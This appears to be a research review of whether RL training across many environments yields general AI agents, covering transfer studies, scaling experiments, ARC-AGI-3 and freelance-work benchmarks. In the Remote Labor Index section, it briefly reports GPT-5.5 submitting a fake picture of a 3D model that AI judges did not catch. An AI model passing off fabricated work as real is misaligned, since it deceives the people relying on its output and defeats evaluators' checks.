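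The two groups started from different kinds of model, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a model straight from pretraining, while Hu and colleagues deliberately avoided such models. A model that has only learned to predict text often loses marks because it doesn't answer in the form the test requires. RL on almost any subject can correct this and so raise scores everywhere. On HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains made-up information, Huan and colleagues' model scored 36% before training. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so the model must have failed partly because of how it answered. Huan and colleagues' results are good evidence that RL does less damage than imitation, but they probably overstate how much mathematical skill carries over.

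Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, show that some subjects benefit much more than others from training on a different subject. They trained 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from a different subject. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output improved substantially only when the model trained on problems of the same kind. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the models had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so RL on other subjects could draw out those abilities.

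This would make some transfer less valuable than it looks. If many kinds of training can draw out the same hidden ability, a lab gets that gain only once, not with each new environment. Training on other subjects also raised scores less on harder tests than on easy ones.

Making the training problems harder can reduce transfer. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues removed the easier mathematics problems, the 7B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming problems, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A trainer who selects tasks only for how much they improve the target skill could therefore miss declines in other skills.

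### Different work on the same computer

In Xi and colleagues' experiment, each new environment had new commands as well as new tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, varied the tasks but kept the commands the same. Their models always used a plain Linux container with tools for running shell commands, editing files and ending the attempt.

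The training tasks were questions about ordinary documents, such as news articles, fiction and exam material. The researchers put the documents in the container as files, often among irrelevant ones, so the model had to find the right passage before it could answer. They call this method LLM-in-Sandbox-RL and tested it on quite different work, including mathematics, chemistry and software repair.

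After RL in the container, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on every test it took there. Its mathematics score rose from 32.5% to 53.3% and its chemistry score from 49.3% to 63.3%. RL on the same questions without the container barely changed its mathematics score in the container, so practice with the container mattered.

However, much of the 21-point gain in mathematics came from correcting the model's poor use of the computer. Before training, the model scored 46.0% when it answered directly. With a computer, it scored lower, took almost 24 turns per task and used few of the container's capabilities. After training, it took 7 turns and used the computer more effectively. The fairest measure of what it gained from having a computer is the rise of about 7 points, from 46.0% without one before training to 53.3% with one afterward.

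A stronger model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, already used the container well and gained less. Its score on questions about long documents rose from 23.9% to 36.1%, and it solved 48% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 45%. Its scores in biomedicine and instruction following fell slightly.

The content of the training tasks still mattered, even though the tools stayed the same. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the small model on software repairs instead, it got better at software, but its physics score fell from 25.6% to 21.2%. Their main result still suggests that a company can rely less on transfer by giving its agent the same general tools for every job, because the agent then has less to learn when the job changes.

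### Office tasks and outside benchmarks

Surge AI, a data supplier, has tested transfer with a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B. It trained the model on office work in 27 categories, with tasks that typically take 25 to 40 or more turns and combine tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet reader and a calendar. The company sells these environments, and its *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers data to some labs under the slogan "Train first. Pay if it works." Surge AI therefore has a strong commercial interest in showing that skills transfer.

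After training, the model's score rose by 17.3 points on new tasks from the same collection. It also rose on three public benchmarks that Surge AI hadn't used in training: by 9.6 points on Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools), 5.3 on τ²-Bench (conversations with simulated customers), and 3.5 on BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly). It isn't surprising that the largest of these gains was on Toolathlon, because the collection shares its name and style of task. The smaller gains on the other two benchmarks are better evidence of broad transfer.

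These gains came from supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. The model failed most of the tasks at first, so Surge AI fine-tuned it on examples before RL, during which it gave partial credit. With pass-or-fail scoring, only 16.8% of the training tasks produced any reward in four attempts, compared with 82.7% when the grader counted how many requirements the model had met. Some new behaviors, such as making several independent tool calls at once, appeared only after RL.

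In a follow-up, Surge AI reports that training on office tasks, with no coding, also raised the same model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, by 5.8 points. The company thinks the model got better at choosing the right goal, keeping track of it and checking the result. In one software task, the model had to preserve certain control characters while decoding text. Before training, it preserved them but then undid its work to satisfy an outdated test. After training, it identified the test as outdated and kept the correct behaviour.

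Examples like this are suggestive, but Surge AI chose them from cases the model had failed before training and passed afterwards. The company calls its account an interpretation of the model's behaviour and doesn't claim to know what changed inside it. Office work and coding also overlap, since agents often write small scripts to process spreadsheets. Still, fixing an unfamiliar codebase is different enough from updating a library catalogue that the gain is hard to dismiss. Surge AI's *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) also reports gains on outside benchmarks for another large open model, GLM 4.6.

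### Which skills carry over

Ways of working seem to transfer when the new environment also rewards them. Writing a short search query is useful for answering questions and for shopping, and producing the required file before stopping is useful in almost any office or codebase. Knowledge of a particular environment's objects, commands and rules is much less useful elsewhere. For example, knowing where things are in a simulated kitchen doesn't help an agent answer a factual question.

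The evidence on checking for mistakes is mixed. After training in the container, Cheng, Huang and colleagues' small model used phrases such as "let's verify" about 37 times per answer, up from 20, even when it had no computer to use. But counting phrases doesn't show whether the checks caught any errors, and the count hardly changed for the larger model.

Agents' ability to recover from mistakes may depend on having trained in a similar environment. Zhu and colleagues' agents became better at repairing errors on the kinds of task they had trained on. Xi and colleagues analyzed failed attempts in WebShop and found that agents trained in other environments lost track of what they had already done in 21.9% of their failures, compared with 4.3% for agents trained in WebShop. In every setting, more than 10% of failures came from overconfidence, where agents settled on an answer without checking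 it further.

RL doesn't always lengthen a model's reasoning. In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' single-subject runs, answers grew longer with training on mathematics and science but shorter with training on code, logic and tables. Whether a model reasons at all may matter more for transfer than how long it reasons. Liu and colleagues found that letting a model think step by step during RL helped preserve its scores in other environments, even though it didn't always improve results in the training environment.

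### From small models to frontier ones

Xi and colleagues' average gain of 3 or 4 points isn't a good estimate of what a frontier lab would get from a new environment. Their small models had obvious weaknesses that practice could fix. A frontier model already avoids pasting a whole shopping request into a search box, so training in SearchQA would probably do little to improve its shopping. Frontier models also train on many kinds of tasks together, which may prevent them from depending on one environment's quirks.

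There is also no good evidence that size alone improves transfer. Xi and colleagues' 3B and 7B models gained almost the same amount outside their training environments. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found similar patterns at 7B and 32B. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same families and found that gains in the training subjects grew more with size than gains elsewhere. Surge AI's results show that a model with 122 billion parameters can still gain from training on other kinds of work, but these results come from a seller, and the training combined RL with imitation.

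The small-model experiments are more useful for deciding what a lab should measure. Surge AI points out that testing a model on new tasks from the training collection can't show whether it has learned the quirks of its tools or grader, because those tasks share the same quirks. A frontier lab can check for this by keeping whole environments out of training and testing the model in them before and after each addition to the training collection. It also needs to test older skills, since Xi and colleagues' 7B model became very good at BabyAI but lost almost two-thirds of its score in WebShop.

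## Does training in more environments produce more general agents?

Training an agent in one environment gives it small and unpredictable gains in others. Labs therefore train in many environments at once, hoping that variety will force the agent to learn habits that work anywhere. The effect of variety is hard to test because a larger collection of environments usually means more tasks and more training, either of which could improve the agent on its own.

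### Attempts, tasks and environments

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things people call scaling environments: adding attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with different rules.

By this definition, some very large collections mainly add tasks. For example, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team made about 800,000 software tasks by planting bugs in existing code.

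To decide whether two environments differ, Zhang, Kong and colleagues ask whether an agent could tell them apart. Let $z_t$ be everything the agent could record at step $t$: what it observed, what it did and what feedback it got. An agent with policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) that spends $H$ steps in environment $E$ produces a probability distribution over such records. The distance between two environments is

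$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are and $\Pi$ is a chosen set of probing policies. In words, the distance is the largest difference that any of the probing agents would meet within $H$ steps. If it is zero, the two environments are the same to those agents, even if their underlying code has nothing in common.

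The test is better at exposing duplicates than at finding useful variety. It would measure some distance between a shopping site and a copy that differs only in its date format, although an agent would have almost nothing new to learn from the copy. The test also requires starting both environments from equivalent states, or it could count two tasks in the same container as two environments.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues argue that agents need practice with many sets of rules to cope with new ones, but they did not train agents to test this. They accept that adding tasks can be enough for an agent that will always use the same interface.

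### Ten thousand game levels

Earlier RL research gives some idea of how much variety an agent may need. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. In their 2020 paper, agents that trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before the gap closed.

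A new level has a new layout but the same controls and rules, so in the terms above Procgen varied tasks. Its agents also began with no knowledge, while a pretrained language model can generalize within an environment from much less, as Xi and colleagues' model did in WebShop. The figure of 10,000 therefore doesn't apply to them. Researchers can still use Procgen's method with language models, changing the amount of variety in training and testing only on what the agent hasn't seen.

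### Four hundred kinds of puzzle

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models. They built 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list, solving a Sudoku and integrating a function. Each program adapts the difficulty to the model. For example, once the model gets 90% of the hardest current sorting problems right, the program starts to generate longer lists.

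They trained each of four models, of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of these environments, using the same set-up each time, and then tested them on 50 held-out environments. All four models did better on the held-out environments as the number of training environments grew. Variety itself seems to have helped, because a single environment can generate unlimited problems and so even the models trained on only a few weren't short of data.

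The test environments resembled the training ones in some ways, though. Zeng and colleagues picked the 50 test environments at random from the full 400, which include some close relatives, such as two versions of the logic puzzle Binario and two counting problems about greatest common divisors. If one of a pair landed in the test set, the other had a 64% chance of being among the 256 training environments, and a much smaller chance of being in the collections of 16 or fewer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice on near-copies of the test environments. The model also does much the same thing in all 400 environments: it reads a problem and writes an answer. By Zhang, Kong and colleagues' definition, they are closer to 400 families of tasks than to 400 environments.

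The most prominent result in *RLVE* compares training in 400 environments with further training on a model's original problems, not with training in fewer environments. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on the 136,000 *ProRL* problems. Another 1,100 GPU-hours in all 400 environments raised its average on six tests of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 points, while another 3,600 GPU-hours on the original problems raised it by only 0.49.

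New environments can evidently restart progress in a model that has stopped improving on its old training data. But we can't tell from this comparison whether 400 environments are better than 40, because the new material also differed in content and had adaptive difficulty. Zeng and colleagues trained models on the same 256 environments with and without adaptive difficulty, and the models trained with it did better, so adaptive difficulty probably accounts for part of the 3.37 points.

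### Twenty thousand problems, divided two ways

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 coding problems of a single type and another copy on 5,000 problems of each of four types, keeping the total number of problems constant. In the first type, the model writes a program that fits a description and some examples. In the other three, it predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a program fail a test.

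The copy that trained on four types did better in mathematics, which neither copy had trained on. On ordinary coding problems, it did slightly worse when each copy had one attempt, but better when each had ten. Training on a single type also made the model too specialized in easy problems and worse at medium ones, and training on all four types avoided this.

Adding more tasks of one kind helped much less. When Sancaktar and colleagues used 81,000 real coding-contest problems instead of 25,000, scores still levelled off early.

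But equal numbers of problems don't guarantee equal difficulty. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on medium problems did better on medium and hard test problems than one trained only on easy ones. If the four types differed in difficulty, that could explain part of the advantage. And because the only comparison was between one type and four, we can't tell whether variety mattered or whether one of the three added types was especially useful.

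### Hundreds of simulated apps

Environments for tool-using agents are closer to what labs buy. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 simulated apps for uses such as shopping, travel and finance, each with its own database and about 35 tools. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in 10, 100 or 526 of these apps and tested it on public benchmarks. Training in 10 apps badly damaged its performance. Training in 100 brought substantial gains, and training in 526 brought more.

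The number of tasks may have risen along with the number of environments. The largest run had 3,315 tasks, about six per environment, and drew 64 tasks in each of up to 96 training steps, so it used each task about twice. If the run with 10 environments also had about six tasks per environment and trained for as many steps, it used each of its roughly 60 tasks about 100 times. Its collapse could then be due more to repetition than to having too few environments.

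Other results in the same paper show that the gains depend heavily on factors besides the number of environments. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.9 before training on BFCLv3, an earlier version of the function-calling benchmark that Surge AI used. It scored 55.7 after training with a grader that relied on code alone, and 64.5 after training in the same environments with a grader that also used a language model's judgement. The gains were also concentrated on easy tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on the tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and by 1.1 points on those that needed the most.

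In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared training in 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The large gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and later additions helped less.

That curve probably overstates what the environments contributed. The score of 18.4% matches that of the ordinary Qwen3-8B model on these tests, while the full Agent-World training begins with supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 attempts by another model, so some of the rise may come from imitating that model. About half of the total rise came from web search, one of the four tests, where the score went from 7% to 47%. If the larger collections of environments also brought more tasks, the curve combines the effects of more tasks and more environments.

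Dong and colleagues also tried training the agent on tasks aimed at its weaknesses. A second model identified these weaknesses from the agent's failures in a set of test environments and guided the creation of new tasks to address them. After a 14-billion-parameter model had trained on the main collection, two rounds of this process raised its score by 5.2 points on τ²-Bench, the benchmark of conversations with simulated customers.

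The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that gains also rose steadily with the number of environments in EnvScaler, a collection of 191. But Wang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter EnvScaler model scored 17 points below its starting model on BFCLv3, while Dong and colleagues found that it scored about 7 points above the starting model on BFCL-V4, the benchmark's next version. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues adapted the tests so that agents reach every tool through two general commands. Because results can vary this much between benchmark versions and test setups, a gain of a few points on one benchmark is weak evidence that an agent has become more general.

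### DeepSeek's synthetic environments

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) provides evidence from a much larger model. The company had an agent build 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. These tasks are about 5% of the agent tasks DeepSeek lists for the model's RL. In one task, the agent plans a three-day trip without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, and its meal budget depends on the price of the second night's hotel.

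To see what these tasks contributed, DeepSeek used RL to train a supervised fine-tuned version of the model on the synthetic tasks alone. Its scores improved substantially on τ²-Bench and two other tool-use benchmarks, all with environments and tools that weren't in its RL training. A related model whose RL covered only code and search did not improve on them.

This is good evidence that practice with some invented tools can help a large model use others, and that practice with code and search isn't always a substitute. But DeepSeek compared different kinds of environment without varying how many there were, so 200 invented environments might have worked as well as 1,827. An invented travel service with its own database and tools also resembles the benchmarks more than a code repository does.

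### Changing one thing at a time

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled of these experiments in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Using models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, they separately varied the numbers of environments, tasks and attempts, each over a 32-fold range. When they varied environments, they kept constant the number of tasks, the number of task-environment pairings (256,000), the attempts at each pairing (eight) and the number of updates, so adding environments reduced the practice in each one without increasing the total amount of training.

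They turned each success rate $p$ on the tests into a loss, $L = -\log p$, and fitted the curve

$$L = L_\infty + K D^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, $K$ is a constant, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $D$ becomes. Each doubling of $D$ removes a fraction $1 - 2^{-\alpha}$ of the loss above $L_\infty$, so a larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement.

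The exponent was largest for environments and smallest for attempts in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of work. He and colleagues then asked why new environments helped. They separated new *worlds* (another code repository, app or website) from new *structures*, which change the tools or rules within a world. For example, a new structure might replace a Python tool that discards earlier commands with one that retains them.

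| What the trainer doubles | Exponent $\alpha$ | Share of removable loss that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Starting content only | 0.07 | 5% |

The figures for tasks and attempts come from an 8-billion-parameter model doing mathematics with a code tool, and they were similar for other work. Most of the benefit of adding environments came from new worlds, while new structures helped about as much as new tasks. A supplier's count of environments can therefore be misleading even if each one is technically distinct. The 128 software environments in He and colleagues' study came from only 11 repositories.

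Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments. This may be why Sancaktar and colleagues gained so little from tripling the number of contest problems. In one pair of runs with equal compute, dividing the data better between environments, tasks and attempts improved results by 14 percentage points.

He and colleagues tested agents in worlds absent from training for software repair and for AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Their web browsing test was easier because it used new tasks on familiar sites. Their evidence on adding worlds also comes from small numbers of worlds. In one comparison, training on 64 environments made from eight worlds worked better than training on 64 variants of a single world, but this doesn't establish whether going from 1,000 worlds to 2,000 would help at the same rate. He and colleagues consider the order of the exponents reliable, but not their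 exact values.

Even so, their results suggest using only part of any additional compute for more environments. Their formula for dividing compute implies that a lab with ten times as much should use about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many attempts at each task and a model 1.8 times as large.

### Choosing and combining environments

Adding environments can also lower scores. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work from images on increasing numbers of environments from a pool of 200, using the same total compute each time. Scores fluctuated as the number of environments grew, and sometimes fell.

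To find out why, they made two versions of the same environments that differed only in whether they showed scenes as pictures or described them in text. They then compared one model trained on the whole mixture with separate models each trained in one environment. Training on the mixture lowered the average score by 1.3% with text and 10.7% with pictures. Since the rules were the same in both versions, conflicting rules can't explain the difference. With pictures, some environments pushed the model's weights in strongly opposed directions, so progress in one could undo progress in another.

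Training on 30 of the 200 environments worked better than training on all of them. Zhu and colleagues chose each one for the abilities it would add, such as identifying a target's position, and avoided environments that duplicated or conflicted with those already chosen. The smaller number may also have helped, because an agent given a fixed amount of training gets more practice in each environment when there are fewer of them.

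DeepSeek also considers more than quantity. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes judging tasks by their difficulty and correctness, and building new environments from failures that the company's employees reported.

A lab can also get more variety by combining environments it already has. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models of three sizes on tasks that each span several environments, and all three improved on combinations not used in training. The two larger models also improved on tasks needing 24 to 28 tool calls, though their training tasks needed at most 14. The agents had already trained in every environment in the new combinations, so the result is closer to the skill-combining experiments than to evidence that an agent can handle unfamiliar rules.

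### What a GPT-3 moment would look like

None of these experiments found the sudden generality that Mechanize's founders predicted by analogy with GPT-3. Where scores rose with the number of environments, they mostly rose gradually, and in *Agent-World* the gains shrank beyond 500 environments. The experiments can't rule out a jump at larger scale, because those that varied the number of environments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, fewer than 2,000 environments, and far less training than a frontier lab can do.

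A steep rise in a benchmark score wouldn't settle the question, because a smooth trend can produce one. Suppose an agent that has trained in 10 worlds succeeds at 1% of unfamiliar tasks, and that He and colleagues' formula holds with $\alpha = 0.44$ and $L_\infty = 0$. The agent would then succeed at 19% of those tasks after training in 100 worlds, 54% after 1,000 and 80% after 10,000. On a chart this would look like a breakthrough, although the same rule applies throughout. (The starting figure is invented, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.)

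A change in how fast agents learn in an environment they have never seen would be a more telling sign of generality. Researchers could test for an equivalent of GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt by placing agents trained in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments in the same unfamiliar one. Each agent would attempt ten tasks in a row, with its weights fixed and a record of its earlier attempts in its context, and the researchers would plot success against the number of attempts.

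If variety just gives agents a larger stock of skills, those trained in more environments would start with higher scores in a new environment but improve at about the same rate. If variety teaches them to adapt, they would also improve faster, and a GPT-3 moment would be a point where the rate of improvement increased abruptly. Zhang, Kong and colleagues propose a similar measure, the agent's score in a new environment after a set number of steps of adaptation. The scaling curves so far plot average success instead, so they don't show whether an agent learns new rules quickly or has already met something similar.

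## How frontier agents perform on tasks made to be unfamiliar

The best agents are far stronger than the models in published transfer experiments, and they have trained on far more. Outsiders can still test them on tasks that are probably unlike anything they have practised. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, comes close to measuring how fast an agent learns a new environment, because the score depends on how many actions the agent needs the first time it plays. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects. Frontier agents have improved enormously on both within about a year, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training environments.

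### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its staff wrote 135 games for the test. In each game, the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to learn what the objects do and what counts as winning. Later levels require it to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

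The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to rule out success through luck or prior knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and random play should almost never win beyond the easy opening levels. The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program that solved both could be half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the games, 25 are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

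Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. In that sense, people can solve all of ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored only about 48% on the public games.

For each level an agent finishes, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the number a fairly efficient human player took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches people on the first level and fails the rest gets 1/15, or 6.7%. The best frontier model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall, so it was mostly failing even the opening levels or finishing them very inefficiently.

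OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Then scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results below, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports most of the latest results. The two columns show scores for two harnesses that handle the agent's memory differently.

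| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (autumn) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | – |

Mowshowitz reported the 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Faisal's December article puts it at 81.2%.

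GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected agents to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. The score doesn't count thinking. A run through the 55 games in these tests cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

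Part of the early difficulty may have come from the format. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, using short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the real test, cleared every level of all five. The comparison is rough, because the public games are easier and text can't fully reproduce a spatial puzzle. The Foundation had argued that perception wasn't the obstacle, since a harness with a hand-written strategy took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game. Perception could have been an obstacle in some games but not in others. If it was an obstacle in many, some of the gain since March came from reading grids better rather than discovering rules better.

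### What the 30-point gap means

With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The adapter uses memory features designed by the model's maker to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

ARC Prize began reporting both kinds of result after OpenAI criticized the original set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Retaining the reasoning and summarizing old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its customers get these same settings in ChatGPT and its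 coding agent, Codex.

The adapter gives the agent no knowledge of the games. By contrast, with the hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in one game but 0% in another, because the harness's strategy didn't fit the second game. The adapter's near-perfect scores come from private games, so they are much better evidence that the model itself can learn new rules.

A 30-point difference can come from extra actions as well as failed games. The formula squares efficiency, so an agent that finished every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would score about 70%. For GPT-6 Astra, at least, the main problem seems to have been failing to finish games. ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that the model solved with both harnesses. If it played all 80 public and semi-private games at all six settings, there were 480 combinations, and its adapter scores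 imply that it solved nearly all of them with the adapter. It would then have solved only about a third with the standard harness.

Lost reasoning can't fully explain those failures. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it when its private reasoning was turned off. There was presumably no private reasoning to preserve then, so how each harness handles a long record must also matter.

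GPT-6.2 Astra therefore generalizes well to new games when its memory works as usual, and less well when its memory works differently. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, but the standard harness removes it. The model can still write notes, though. A person who knew they would forget each day's thinking overnight would learn to keep a thorough diary, and a fully general agent should learn to use its notes in the same way. ARC Prize agrees that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

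The 100% figure is a reasonable guide for a company that uses the agent with OpenAI's own memory tools, but the 70.3% is more relevant if the company plans to put the agent inside different software. Training with varied harnesses might narrow the gap.

Better memory accounts for only part of the rise since March. GPT-5.6 Sol, using retained reasoning and summaries, scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra used the same two features and scored 99.9% on harder private games, so most of that difference must come from the model.

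An open model can also score well with a well-designed harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running a compressed Qwen model on a single graphics card without internet access. The system writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which it can consult after its context fills up, and it never trains on the test games. Frieder built it for this competition, though, so its score is weaker evidence of generality than a similar score from a general-purpose model.

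Even a perfect score shows only that an agent can handle a narrow kind of novelty, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks. The model's results on freelance work support his expectation.

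### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI labs, built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from 240 projects that professionals had already completed. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes the written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The work includes architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers test agents on 230 projects that they haven't published, to keep those projects out of training data.

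Human judges open the files, compare the agent's work with the professional's, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. An agent's *automation rate* is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards. Their judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

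In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, the best was Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for its new model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

These figures reflect improvements in the harnesses as well as the models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, describes a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

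The results also depend on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in July and found that they overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself. Anthropic doesn't state in its table who judged the work behind its 41.3% figure. The increase from 17.9% within one model family is still impressive if Anthropic tested both models in the same way.

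GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 20.8% on the freelance projects. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent can see almost immediately whether a move worked or the level is finished. A freelance project provides no such signal, so the agent has to judge whether a client would accept its work, such as a floor plan. The projects also require skill with particular file formats and design conventions, which ARC-AGI-3 excludes by design.

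The Remote Labor Index tests agents on new projects, but the kinds of work are familiar. A lab could commission similar projects for training without seeing the private ones, and companies that want the work done would have no reason to object. The projects are also easier to delegate than most jobs, because the researchers excluded work that required talking to a client or waiting to see results. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't imply that AI could automate whole professions.

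### Work at Epoch AI

In a test closer to an ordinary job, Epoch AI gave agents 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The agents had to gather context themselves. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and a model can meet most of a task's requirements without producing something its employer would use. But the judges know the work well and Epoch isn't selling the models, so the result is good evidence that an agent can master unfamiliar games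 and still not be ready to replace a researcher.

### Can training environments take the credit?

It isn't clear whether labs' training environments produced these gains. If they did, that would be the strongest evidence yet for buying more of them. Labs don't publish these environments, and other things changed at the same time. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Its pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in early 2026, so we can't infer the cause of the gains from their timing.

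Labs may also have trained on tasks that resemble the tests. The Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, which use grids of numbers that stand for colours. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a lab could go much further. The lab could have a model invent and solve similar tasks, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After training on millions of such tasks, little in the test could be new to the model.

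The private ARC-AGI-3 games make this harder because they differ from the public ones. A lab could still write thousands of its own grid games that come without instructions. If GPT-6 Astra trained on such games, its score would be good evidence that environments teach the skills they cover, but much weaker evidence that they produce general agents. No public evidence settles whether it did.

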